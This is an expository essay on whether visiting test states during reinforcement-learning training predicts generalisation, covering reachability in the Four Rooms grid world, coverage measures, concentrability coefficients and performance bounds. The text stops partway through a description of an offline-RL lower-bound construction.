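# Does Visiting the Test States During Training Predict Whether a Reinforcement-Learning Policy Generalises?

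## Training tasks, test tasks and the states they share

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Much research tests an agent on exactly the task it trained on, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Outside the laboratory, the agent usually faces different tasks from those it trained on. For example, a delivery robot trains in some buildings and works in others, and its owner would like to know beforehand how well it will do.

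One way to make that forecast is to check whether the situations, or states, in the new task came up during training, or could have. If so, the agent has had a chance to learn what to do in them. How well this check predicts generalisation depends heavily on what counts as a state and on what the agent did with the states it met.

### One task: the Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as one play of a game.

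For a decision process to be Markov, its state must include everything about the past that affects the future, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. If a door opens only for an agent that picked up a key ten steps ago, whether the agent has the key must be part of the state.

Much of the evidence on coverage comes from a small grid world called Four Rooms, part of the Minigrid collection of test environments. Walls divide a square grid into four rooms joined by doorways one square wide. The agent stands on one square, faces one of four directions, and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal square and 0 otherwise. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) shrank the grid to nine squares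 a side, which leaves rooms of three squares by three. Counting the four doorways, the agent has 40 places to stand and 160 combinations of place and heading, few enough for a computer to check every one. The agent sees the whole grid, so nothing relevant is hidden from it.

A state in Four Rooms includes the agent's square and heading, the positions of the doorways and the position of the goal. The doorways are included because they determine where a forward step hits a wall, and the goal's position because it determines the reward. Two agents on the same square, facing the same way, are therefore in different states if their grids differ by one doorway. This definition determines which test tasks count as covered.

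A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when π chooses the actions. The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following π. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible return.

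In Four Rooms with γ = 0.99, a state ten actions from the goal has a value of 0.99⁹, or about 0.914, under an optimal policy. If the agent first makes a needless turn and then undoes it, the return falls to 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895. The values of the right and wrong first actions differ by less than 0.02. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value can therefore choose wrongly because of small estimation errors.

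Where do the estimates come from? The Q-values of an optimal policy satisfy Bellman's equation, which for an environment without randomness reads

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Q-learning, a common family of algorithms, nudges the left side towards the right side after each observed step. But the right side contains an estimate too. If the agent has never tried the actions at s′, its guess about them leaks back into its estimate for s. The name for learning one estimate from another in this way is bootstrapping.

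The on-policy distribution, written ρπ, gives the share of time that a policy π spends in each state over very many episodes. For example, a deterministic optimal policy that starts twelve actions from the goal acts in only twelve of the roughly 160 states that its grid allows.

### Many tasks: contexts and zero-shot policy transfer

Researchers use the contextual Markov decision process to describe training on some tasks and testing on others. The context is whatever makes one task differ from another, such as a level number, a floor plan or a goal. Kirk and colleagues write the full state as a pair (s′, c), where s′ is the part that can change from step to step (above, s′ meant the next state) and c is the context, which stays the same until the episode ends. The context can affect the rewards, the transitions, the starting states and what the agent observes. In Four Rooms, it consists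 of the doorway positions, the goal, and the agent's starting place and heading.

A zero-shot policy transfer problem consists of a contextual Markov decision process, a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The agent gets a fixed amount of interaction with the training contexts, and the aim is to maximise its expected return on the test contexts without further learning. Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, is a typical example. Its standard protocol trains a policy for 25 million steps on 200 levels and then tests it on the full range of levels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version in which the training and test contexts come from the same distribution but never overlap.

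A popular measure of generalisation is the generalisation gap, the return on training contexts minus the return on test contexts. A policy that acts at random will usually have a gap of about zero, since it is equally bad at both. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at test performance first and treating the gap as a supplement. It also makes sense to forecast test performance, because the person deploying the agent wants to know whether it will reach the goal. In Four Rooms, rewards are 1 or 0, so the average undiscounted return on test contexts is the fraction of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal.

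In the contextual setting, if the agent can observe everything that affects transitions and rewards, its first observation already contains all the relevant facts about the context. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues show that one can then rewrite the whole family of tasks as a single Markov decision process in which the context only determines the starting state. A new floor plan, for example, becomes a new starting state in the same process. This makes it possible to ask whether the agent could have reached a test task during training. A test task is reachable, roughly, if some sequence of actions leads from a training start to the test start with non-zero probability.

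The problem remains hard even with this simplification, which fails when the agent sees only part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, gives the example of an agent that sees a door in a maze. The same picture could come from many locations, each requiring a different action. The agent must therefore use its history of observations and actions. Counting the pictures it has seen before would overstate how much of the maze it has learned.

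The definition also does not guarantee that transfer is possible. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct families of tasks in which the training contexts give no usable information about the test contexts. Any prediction that a policy will generalise therefore has to assume some link between the two. Shared states are one possible link, and an attractive one because researchers can count them in a small environment.

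### Why the single-task rule fails

An agent that will only face its training task needs to act well just in the states that its best policy visits. If it does, it gets the maximum return, regardless of how it would act elsewhere. Spending effort on other states may even be harmful, since a neural network has limited capacity and could waste some of it on states the agent will never visit.

Under transfer this reasoning fails, because the states that matter are those on the best policy's path through the *test* task. The simplest way to make these differ from the states on the best training path is to change the starting point. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a five-by-five grid in which the agent always starts training episodes in one corner and the goal lies at the other end of the same edge.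 Four moves along the edge solve the training task. At test time only the starting point changes, to a corner on the opposite side of the grid. An agent that learned only the four moves along the edge has no basis for choosing its first move from there.

That example uses a table of Q-values with a separate entry for every state and action. Each entry stays at its initial value until the agent tries that action in that state, whereas a neural network might apply what it learned on one square to a similar square. With a table, any advantage from wider experience must therefore come directly from the states and actions the agent has tried.

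An agent can also reach unfamiliar states in a test task that starts in a familiar one. A policy that is slightly imperfect in a new context makes a mistake, lands in a state it rarely saw in training, and is then more likely to make another. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is common in games like Procgen's, and compare it to a known problem in imitation learning, where a program that copies an expert never sees how to recover from errors the expert does not make. An agent that explored more in training will have visited at least some of those states. The 25-square grid shows that states off the best path can matter, but how often they do in a video game is an empirical question.

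### Where the training data come from

In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions determine the data it learns from. Exploration means passing up the action that currently looks best in order to find out something new. The simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer lowered ε from 1, where every action is random, to 0.01 during training, and varied how quickly it fell. Other methods add a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar choices, such as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state.

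Many agents keep their experience in a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the algorithm samples to learn from. The buffer usually has a fixed size and discards the oldest steps first, so an agent can have visited states that it no longer learns from. In their Four Rooms experiments, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues trained agents with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, for 8 million steps with a buffer of 500,000. By the end, an ordinary DQN agent's buffer held only the latest sixteenth of its experience. If the agent explored mostly at the beginning, much of what it had found was no longer in the buffer.

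DQN can use old data because it is an off-policy method, which means it learns about its best policy from steps that other policies took, including its own earlier versions. On-policy methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), need fresh data from the current policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes this as a tight coupling between collecting data and learning. Once an on-policy agent has found a good route, it therefore trains almost entirely on the states along that route, even if it explored widely before. An off-policy agent can keep learning from the other states it visited, but bootstrapping may give it poor estimates there.

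A network trained on narrow data can also learn a spurious correlation, which is a link between an observed feature and the right action that holds in the training data but not in general. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues describe a cross-shaped world with the goal at its centre and four training contexts, each with its own background colour and starting arm. Along the best routes, the colour alone predicts the correct move, so a network can collect full reward in training while ignoring the agent's position. Such a network has no basis for choosing a move when the background is white. But the ends of the arms connect, so an agent that explores beyond the best routes can visit all four arms with every colour, producing data in which the correct move depends on position rather than colour.

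The white cross is a difficult case for predicting generalisation from coverage. The background is never white in the coloured worlds, so every test state is new to the agent, whichever way it trained and however much it explored. If exploring still helps, it does so by changing what the network learns from the states the agent did see.

### The question

Given the training data and a test task, can the coverage of states tell us in advance whether the policy will succeed?

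A forecast based on which states the agent visited in training could be wrong in both directions. An agent may have visited every state the test requires and still misjudge what to do there, as the narrow margin between right and wrong actions in Four Rooms suggests. Or it may have visited none of them and succeed because its network learned something general. The forecast is also hard to make, because the relevant states are those a good policy would visit in the test task, and researchers usually don't have a list of them before testing. They can write out the list for Four Rooms because it is small, but for a Procgen game they have to argue about which states are probably on it.

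## How to define and measure whether test states were covered

The weakest definition counts a state as covered if the agent could have reached it during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer call a state reachable if some sequence of actions, performed in the training contexts, has a non-zero probability of ending in it. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues specify in their version that a state counts even if it can be reached from only one training start. The set of all reachable states, written S_r, depends on the training contexts and the rules of the environment, not on the learning algorithm, the length of training or what the agent actually did.

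### Reachable and unreachable contexts

The reachable set is closed, meaning that no action leads out of it. Suppose one sequence of actions ends in state s with probability p > 0, and a second leads from s to s′ with probability q > 0. Performing one after the other ends in s′ with probability at least p × q > 0, so s′ is reachable too. The argument assumes that the combined sequence fits into one episode. If training episodes stop after 100 steps and s′ is 120 steps from every training start, the agent will never see s′ in training, even though s′ is reachable by definition. This hardly matters in Four Rooms, but it could in a large maze.

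A test context is reachable if its starting state is in S_r. Because S_r is closed, every later state in the test episode is also in S_r, including those the agent enters by mistake. The first state is therefore enough to classify the whole test task, and a policy that acts optimally throughout S_r will also act optimally in any reachable test task. S_r may also contain large regions that test episodes never enter.

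A context is unreachable if its starting state lies outside S_r. In Four Rooms, the agent can turn and walk but cannot move the doorways or the goal, so a test context is reachable only if some training context has the same doorways and goal. To build a reachable test set, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer took their 40 training contexts and changed only the agent's square and heading. For the unreachable set, they took those 40 reachable test contexts and replaced the doorways with an arrangement absent from training.

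A context can look ordinary and still be unreachable. Moving one doorway by one square is enough if no training context has the resulting layout. Reachability also depends on what the agent can change. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore-Go* that two tasks can share states if the agent can rearrange one to resemble the other. If the agent in Four Rooms could push the goal around, many contexts that are now separate would share states.

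### Turning contexts into starting states

The definition compares states, while a test task comes as a context: a floor plan, a goal, a starting place. An appendix by Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues shows how to get from one to the other. Write φ(s) for what the agent observes in the full state s = (s′, c), with s′ again as the changeable part and c as the context. The derivation assumes that the observation settles the reward and the chances of each next state:

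R(s, a) = R(φ(s), a) for every state s and action a,

with a matching equation for the transition function T.

The rest takes four steps.

1. Build a new decision process whose states are the observations, ŝ = φ(s).
2. Copy the rewards across, so that R̂(ŝ, a) = R(φ(s), a), and define the new transitions from T in the same way. Several full states may share an observation, but by the assumption they also share rewards and transitions, so it makes no difference which one supplies the values.
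3. Work out the starting distribution by drawing a context, drawing a starting state within it and recording the observation. For a finite number of contexts, p̂(ŝ₀) = Σ p(c) · P(φ(s′, c) = ŝ₀ | c), where the sum runs over the contexts.
4. For training, replace p(c) by an equal weight of 1/n on each of the n training contexts.

Training and testing now use the same process, and the context affects only the starting state. An optimal policy for the new process is also optimal for the original family of tasks.

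Without the first step, every new context in Four Rooms would be unreachable by definition, and the idea of a reachable context would be useless there. The context includes the agent's starting square and stays fixed for the whole episode, so if one compared the raw pairs (s′, c), an agent that walked to a square would never be in the same state as an agent that began there. But the observation does not show where the agent began. In the 2023 version, it consists of four 9 × 9 layers, which mark the agent, the square in front of it, the walls and the goal. Both agents receive the same observation, so the first step assigns them the same state.

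Only situations that look the same merge in this way. The background colour affects neither rewards nor transitions, so the states of the white cross are new only because the colour is part of the image. If it were removed from the image, the same test context would become fully reachable. Any coverage figure therefore applies to both an environment and a particular way of observing it.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) argues that an agent trained on a limited set of contexts faces a kind of partial observability at test time, even if each image contains all the relevant facts. Many different environments remain consistent with what the agent saw in training, and it does not know which of them it is in. In the rewritten process, the transitions from a new observation exist, but the agent has no data on them.

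### Cases that strain the definition

The joint angles of a robot arm are real numbers, so an agent will almost never hit one exact combination. For continuous states, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues therefore count a state as reachable if some sequence of actions gets arbitrarily close to it. This weakens closure, because the argument above began its second sequence in s itself, and the agent may now only get near s. The difference is harmless if similar positions lead to similar outcomes, but it may matter if s lies exactly at the edge of a table. Percentage coverage also stops being meaningful, because a finite run visits 0% of a continuous space, so measuring coverage requires deciding how near counts as a visit.

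Partial observation causes a more serious problem, because the agent's history of observations and actions then takes the place of the state. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues expect wider coverage of histories to help with new ones, but they do not formalise this. If histories are simply treated as states, almost every new context becomes unreachable. A test episode starts with a history of one observation, and a training history is that short only at the start of a training episode. The agent could therefore pass through the test's starting state many times during training episodes without ever having the same history there.

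In experiments with the first-person game ViZDoom, the agent's memory was reset partway through training episodes, after a period of exploration. The agent then continued as if it had just started at that spot, so its training included the short histories needed for new starting positions.

If an environment has one-way transitions, an episode of an unreachable task can include reachable states. The reachable set is closed, so an agent cannot leave it, but an agent that starts outside can enter. Suppose a test episode begins on a ledge that did not exist in training, and the agent drops from it into a familiar room and cannot climb back. The context is unreachable, yet most of the episode may take place in reachable states. Both the 2024 paper and its 2026 successor exclude such cases by assuming that an unreachable start leads only to unreachable states. The 2024 paper notes that this assumption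 holds for ergodic environments, roughly those in which the agent can always get back to where it was. For a forecast, it would be more sensible to split the episode at the drop, since the agent needs to generalise only on the ledge.

A test set can contain both reachable and unreachable contexts. The paper defines generalisation as reachable when every test start lies in S_r and unreachable when none does, so a mixed set fits neither definition. Mixed sets can easily arise when researchers test on the full range of contexts, as Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues did in simulated robot tasks after training on as few as five starting configurations. If half the test starts are reachable, a success rate of 80% could mean 80% on both halves, or 100% on the reachable half and 60% on the other. Researchers need a separate success rate for each half to know whether coverage predicted success.

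### Why a non-zero probability is a low bar

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a chain of states in which the agent has two actions at each step. One moves it a step along the chain and the other ends the episode. Only the last state gives a reward, so until the agent first gets there, it has no reason to prefer either action, and with undirected exploration it chooses at random. If the chain requires 30 correct choices, the agent reaches the end of an episode's chain with probability 2⁻³⁰, so it would need about a billion episodes on average to see the last state once. That state is still reachable, because the right 30 actions always lead to it.

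The odds depend on how the agent explores, so knowing that a state is reachable does not show whether a particular agent has visited it. A popular test called Deep Sea has much the same structure. The agent descends an N × N grid one row at a time and must move right at every step to find a treasure. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode, as *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, and *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) still uses the task for this reason. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes an agent that explores systematically and learns in every episode how to move right from at least one more cell. It solves the task within N episodes, and in (N + 1)/2 on average. For N = 30, that is at most 30 episodes, compared with roughly a billion for random play.

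A state can also be hard to reach through bad luck that no exploration method can overcome. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, give a toy example in which even the best action leads to a certain state with a probability of only one in a million. They replace "non-zero" with a threshold δ. A state s at step h of an episode is δ-significant if

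max P_h^π(s) ≥ δ,

where P_h^π(s) is the probability that policy π is in s at that step and the maximum runs over all policies. With δ set to one in 100,000, the state in the toy example drops out. The end of the 30-step chain stays in however high the threshold, because the right policy gets there every time. Significance therefore filters out states that are rare for everyone, but not states that are merely hard to find.

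Jin and colleagues can ignore insignificant states because they hardly affect the return from the usual starting states. This reasoning does not apply to new contexts, where test episodes may begin in the one-in-a-million state, and it matters in every episode that does.

### From reachable to learned

A state can be reachable without the agent visiting it. The agent may visit it and later lose the data, or keep the data and still learn the wrong value. The measures below follow these steps in order. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues used the last three in Four Rooms, where a computer can list every reachable state.

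| Measure | How to compute it | What one needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | Search outwards from the training starts | The rules of the environment |
| Explored coverage | Divide the state-action pairs met at any time in training by all reachable pairs | The reachable set and a full training log |
| Buffer coverage | Divide the distinct states now in the replay buffer by all reachable states | The reachable set and the contents of the buffer |
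| Value error | Average the gap between the agent's highest Q-value and the optimal value, over all reachable states | The reachable set and the optimal value of every state in it |

Explored coverage never falls during training, but buffer coverage can fall as old steps drop out. The 2023 experiments avoided this by using a buffer of 500,000 steps, the full length of training, so the agent kept everything it had seen. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because one counts state-action pairs and the other counts states. If an agent has tried only one of the three actions available in a state, that state is fully covered when counting states but only one-third covered when counting state-action pairs.

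Every state in the buffer was visited, and every visited state is reachable, but the last step of the ladder, accurate learning, is not a subset of the earlier ones. A network may give accurate values for states that were never visited in training, so a forecast based on coverage can be too pessimistic.

Value error is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the state ten actions from the goal, the right first action is worth 0.914 and a needless turn 0.895. If the agent values the right action correctly but overrates the turn by 0.019, its highest Q-value is off by less than 0.001, yet it picks the wrong action. If it instead underrates every action by 0.05, the error is over 50 times larger, but it picks the right action. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer measured the fraction of the reachable space in which the agent's preferred action is optimal, which is more relevant to the forecast. But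 this measure also requires a solution to the task, so it is mainly useful for testing the theory in small worlds.

### Counting the states in Four Rooms

The size of the 2023 grid suggests that an efficient agent needs only a small part of the reachable set. The agent can stand on 40 squares, but the episode ends at the goal, so it can act on only 39. With four headings, that makes 156 states for each combination of doorways and goal. This count is calculated from the grid's dimensions and does not appear in the paper.

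The reachable set has at most 40 × 156 = 6,240 states across the 40 training contexts. It is smaller if two contexts share both their doorways and their goal, or if the goal blocks access to part of a room. For example, if both doorways of a room open onto the same corner square and the goal is on that square, an agent that starts in another room ends its episode as it enters and never reaches the rest of the room.

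If the best route in each of the 40 training contexts passes through ten states, the routes together cover about 400 states, or 6.4% of the reachable set. The agent has three actions in each state, so there are 18,720 state-action pairs, and the routes use 2.1% of them. An agent could collect the full reward in every training context without ever trying the other 98% of pairs.

The reachable set is a small part of the environment. If the doorway in each of the four dividing walls can be in any of three places, there are 3⁴ = 81 floor plans. With 40 possible goal squares, that makes 3,240 combinations of floor plan and goal. Training uses at most 40 of them, or about 1.2%.

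These figures don't apply to the 2026 experiments. Their unreachable test set alone contains 200 different doorway arrangements, more than a grid of this size allows, so the rooms must have been larger or the doorways placed differently.

### Weighting states by their use in the test task

All the measures so far treat reachable states equally. A forecast about a particular test task should give more weight to the states that matter there. Let ρ(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s during testing, and let D be the set of states in the training data. Test-weighted coverage is then

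C = Σ ρ(s) · 1[s ∈ D],

where the sum runs over all states and the bracket equals 1 if s is in the data and 0 otherwise. If a test route passes once through each of ten states and nine are in the data, C is 0.9. This does not mean a 90% chance of success. The agent must get through the tenth state too, and if it gets stuck there it collects nothing.

Computing C requires knowing which states the policy will visit in the test task, where "the policy" can mean either an optimal policy or the trained one. An optimal policy's visits show which states the task requires, but finding them means solving the test task first. The trained policy's visits are the states the agent will actually meet, but we can only collect them by running the test, which already gives us the return. Using these visits can also make C misleading. For example, an agent that walks into a familiar wall until time runs out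 visits only states from its training data, so C is 1 even though its reward is 0.

Weltevrede and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the test distribution is generally unknown, and recommend learning to act well in as much of the reachable set, S_r, as possible. For a reachable context, this is a sound substitute for knowing which states the test will visit, because S_r is closed and so contains all of them. It is also inefficient, since most states in S_r will not matter for any given test.

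C has another weakness: a state counts as present whether it appears in the data once or 50,000 times. The density ratio takes frequency into account. In the notation of *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (2023), adapted here to a test task, it is

w(s, a) = ρ(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where ρ(s, a) is the share of test time in which the policy takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the share of the training data made up of that pair. A pair that accounts for 10% of test time and 0.1% of the data has a ratio of 100. If the policy needs a pair that the data lack altogether, the ratio is infinite, even if the need arises once in a million steps. Test-weighted coverage would barely register the same gap.

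One way to soften this is to ignore rare pairs. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) calls a state-action pair at a given step significant for a policy only if the policy visits it with a probability above some threshold, and bounds the ratio only for such pairs. Defining significance by the test policy's visits in the test task also answers the objection about rare starting states, because a state where test episodes often begin will be significant. But data on those visits is again missing.

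The largest density ratio is called the concentrability coefficient. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) uses its strictest form, which takes the maximum over every policy in some class as well as every state, action and step. A weaker version considers only the optimal policy. With the strict version, we don't have to guess how the agent will behave, but the data must cover everything that any policy in the class might do.

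Xie and colleagues also define coverability, the lowest concentrability that any dataset could have. Like reachability, it is a property of the environment and does not measure the data a particular agent collected. It never exceeds the number of state-action pairs, which is 156 × 3 = 468 for one floor plan and goal in the small Four Rooms grid.

For an agent that relies on its history, the density ratio has to compare whole sequences of observations and actions. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) explains that the ratio then grows exponentially with episode length. This work concerns off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's return from data that another policy collected. Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, propose coverage conditions that avoid this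 exponential growth under suitable assumptions. One of them uses beliefs, which give the probability of each hidden state given the history so far. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) describes belief coverage as whether the histories in the data span the underlying physical states.

Many different walks through a maze can leave an agent equally unsure between the same two corridors, so there are far fewer beliefs to count than walks. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) also uses the distance between beliefs, and proves that the resulting coverage is no worse than the original kind. Both approaches were designed to evaluate policies within one environment. In a new context, the agent may not know how to form the right belief.

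Even without hidden states, the coefficients are hard to interpret. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) reviews several versions. The earliest, from Munos (2003), is the largest value of the probability of moving to a state divided by that state's share of the data. Every move in Four Rooms has only one possible outcome, so if the data are spread evenly over the 156 states of one layout, the coefficient is 1 ÷ (1/156) = 156. Any other spread makes it larger, so 156 is the best possible value, though a reader would be unlikely to guess that from the number alone.

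A later version lets the researcher choose the distribution of starting states, which could be the test starts. The result then depends on every state that any policy could reach from those starts, and on the environment's dynamics. Santos and colleagues conclude that it is not obvious which data to collect, especially if the dynamics or the important regions are unknown. They observe that theorists usually deal with this by assuming that the data cover the states and actions well enough.

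## What can be proved from coverage, and what cannot

The strongest link between coverage and test performance is the guarantee that a policy that is optimal throughout the reachable set S_r is also optimal in every reachable test. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer prove this briefly as a corollary, but it assumes a lot about what the agent has learned.

### The guarantee for reachable contexts

Let V*(s) be the highest return obtainable from state s. The corollary is that if a policy π achieves V*(s) from every s in S_r, it achieves the highest possible return in any test whose starting states all lie in S_r. This follows immediately because π achieves the highest possible return from each of those starting states.

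A trained agent gives us only a choice of action in each state, so it is more useful to start from there. Write Q* for the Q-values of an optimal policy, and suppose that in every reachable state π picks an action a with Q*(s, a) = V*(s). Then

V*(s) = E[R(s, a) + γV*(s′)].

No action leads out of S_r, so s′ is reachable too. The policy therefore picks an optimal action there as well, and we can expand V*(s′) in the same way. After n steps,

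V*(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] + γⁿE[V*(sₙ)].

If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as n grows. The remaining terms converge to the return of π, so Vπ(s) = V*(s).

The proof needs both closure and discounting. If an action could lead out of S_r, π might act suboptimally outside it, and the expansion could not continue. Without discounting or a time limit, every state in Four Rooms from which the agent can reach the goal has an optimal value of 1, because the agent can always reach it later. Turning left is then an optimal action everywhere, so an agent that turns left for ever picks an optimal action at each step but never collects any reward.

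The premise concerns optimal behaviour, which visiting the states does not guarantee. Santos and colleagues note that Q-learning with a table of Q-values converges to the optimal policy if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and reduces its learning rate suitably, but no finite run meets this condition. For neural networks, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer accept that the exact optimum may be unattainable and expect only that more diverse data will probably help.

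The guarantee may not be about generalisation at all. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They point out that "even a policy that completely overfits to the reachable state space" would pass the reachable test. In Four Rooms with 40 training contexts, a lookup table with at most 6,240 rows, each giving the right action for one reachable state, would score 100% on the reachable test set. It would have no row for any state with a new doorway arrangement. That may not matter to someone who will deploy the agent only in reachable contexts, but a perfect score there is no evidence that the agent can handle others.

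Optimality throughout S_r is sufficient for success in the reachable test contexts, but it is much more than any particular test requires. If the agent's routes through those contexts cover 400 of the 6,240 states, it could choose wrongly in all the others and still succeed. A network that has learned to find its way from the picture of the grid might also succeed in unreachable contexts, such as a new floor plan.

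### Outside the reachable set

No such guarantee exists for unreachable contexts, where performance can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a test episode starts in an unreachable state and the agent must choose left or right n times. One of the 2ⁿ sequences earns a reward of 1, the others earn nothing, and the agent gets no feedback before the end.

There are 2ⁿ versions of this environment, one for each winning sequence, and they are identical in every reachable state. Training therefore produces the same policy in all of them. Any sequence this policy follows wins in only one version, so its average success rate across the versions is 2⁻ⁿ, and in at least one version it does no better than that. With ten choices, this is less than one in a thousand. Exploring S_r more thoroughly would not help, because nothing in S_r depends on which sequence wins.

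This is a worst case, and real floor plans are more regular. A wall stops the agent in a new layout as it did in the old ones, and a network may have learned this. A prediction that the policy will do well in an unreachable context has to rely on such regularities, which a count of visited states does not measure.

### When the policy is only nearly optimal

Trained policies usually make some mistakes even in familiar states. To find out what these cost in the test, define the action error of π in state s as

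g(s) = V*(s) − E[Q*(s, a)],

where π chooses a. This is the expected loss from letting π choose one action and acting optimally afterwards, so it is never negative. The total loss from a starting state s₀ is then the action error there plus the discounted loss from the next state:

V*(s₀) − Vπ(s₀) = g(s₀) + γE[V*(s₁) − Vπ(s₁)].

Expanding the last term again and again gives

V*(s₀) − Vπ(s₀) = E[g(s₀) + γg(s₁) + γ²g(s₂) + …].

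Now let d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗP(sₜ = s), the discounted share of test time that π spends in s. Averaged over the test starts, the loss is

loss = Σ d(s)g(s) / (1 − γ).

This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved for any two policies. A course note, *Performance Difference Lemma*, derives it by the same repeated expansion. Since no term in the sum is negative, the loss is zero if and only if π makes no error in any state it visits during the test.

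The training data enter through a change of weights. Let μ(s) be the share of the data that comes from state s, and e = Σ μ(s)g(s) the average action error on the training distribution. Let C now stand for the largest density ratio d(s)/μ(s) over the states that π visits in the test. Then d(s) is at most C × μ(s) in each of those states, and therefore

loss ≤ C × e / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, e = 0.01 and C = 5, the loss is at most 5 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.5. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, the best possible return is 10, so a loss of 0.5 is modest. In Four Rooms the return never exceeds 1, so 0.5 is at least half of what the agent could have earned. If γ is 0.99 instead, the same e and C give a bound of 5, which is useless in Four Rooms because the loss cannot exceed 1.

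A policy can fail completely even when e is small. Suppose a Four Rooms agent starts a test episode in a doorway, facing the way it needs to go and ten actions from the goal, with γ = 0.99 and every other route much longer. Its policy is optimal in all but two of the 156 states of this layout. In the starting state it turns left when it should step forward, and in the next state it turns left again when it should turn right. It now faces backwards, and turning left twice is an optimal way to face forward again. Those two turns return it to the starting state, so it spins until time runs out.

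The two mistakes have action errors of about 0.018 each. If the training data are spread evenly over the 156 states, e is only 0.00023. But the agent spends about a quarter of its test time in each of four states, so C is about 40 and the bound is about 0.92. The agent never reaches the goal, so it loses the entire return of 0.914, even though the data cover every state and the policy is right in 154 of them.

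This explains why the bound uses the states that the learned policy visits. Kakade and Langford's own result uses the states that an optimal policy visits, together with a different error. That error is how much one could still gain, on average over the learner's states, by changing one action and then continuing with the current policy. Estimating it doesn't require knowing Q*, but computing e does.

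Kakade and Langford also give a two-state example of how far training data can drift from what a test requires. A policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its policy step by step in the direction that increases reward, starts by spending 20% of its time in one state. As its behaviour in the other state improves, that share falls as low as one in ten million. If the test distribution put 10% of its weight on the first state, the density ratio there would then be a million.

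A single visited test state without training data makes μ(s) zero and C infinite. The bound then gives no information, although the policy may still succeed. One can get a finite bound by treating such states separately. If they take up a share u of discounted test time and no action error exceeds G, then

loss ≤ (C′ × e + u × G) / (1 − γ),

where C′ is the largest ratio over the states that do have data. With γ = 0.9, G = 1 and u = 0.001, the missing states add at most 0.01. If the agent gets stuck in one of them, however, u itself becomes large.

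### Good coverage does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn

The bound takes e as given, so it does not show whether an algorithm can find a policy with a small e when the data are well spread. If the algorithm has to choose from a set of candidate value functions, such as those a particular network can represent, whether it can find such a policy depends on the candidates as well as the data.

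Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that two natural assumptions, realizability and concentrability, are together not enough for efficient learning from a fixed dataset with no further access to the environment. Realizability means that Q* is among the candidate functions. Concentrability here means that the coefficient is finite in the strict sense, which allows for every policy. Learning is efficient if the number of samples it needs does not grow with the number of states.

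Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For any S of at least 9 and any discount γ between ½ and 1, they construct a family of decision processes with at most S states, two actions, two candidate value functions and a concentrability coefficient of at most 16. One of the two candidates is correct for every policy, which is a stronger condition than realizability. Still, any algorithm that uses fewer than about S^(1/3) samples will fall short of the optimal value by at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ) in at least one member of the family.

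The agent in this construction makes only one real decision, between a safe action with a known reward and a risky action that leads to a random room from a hidden subset. Each room in that subset leads to a win or a blank. The remaining rooms are decoys that no policy can reach, and they lead to a bonus or a blank. The safe action is worth as much as a 3/8 chance of winning. The dataset samples all rooms equally, including the decoys, but omits the bonus's value.

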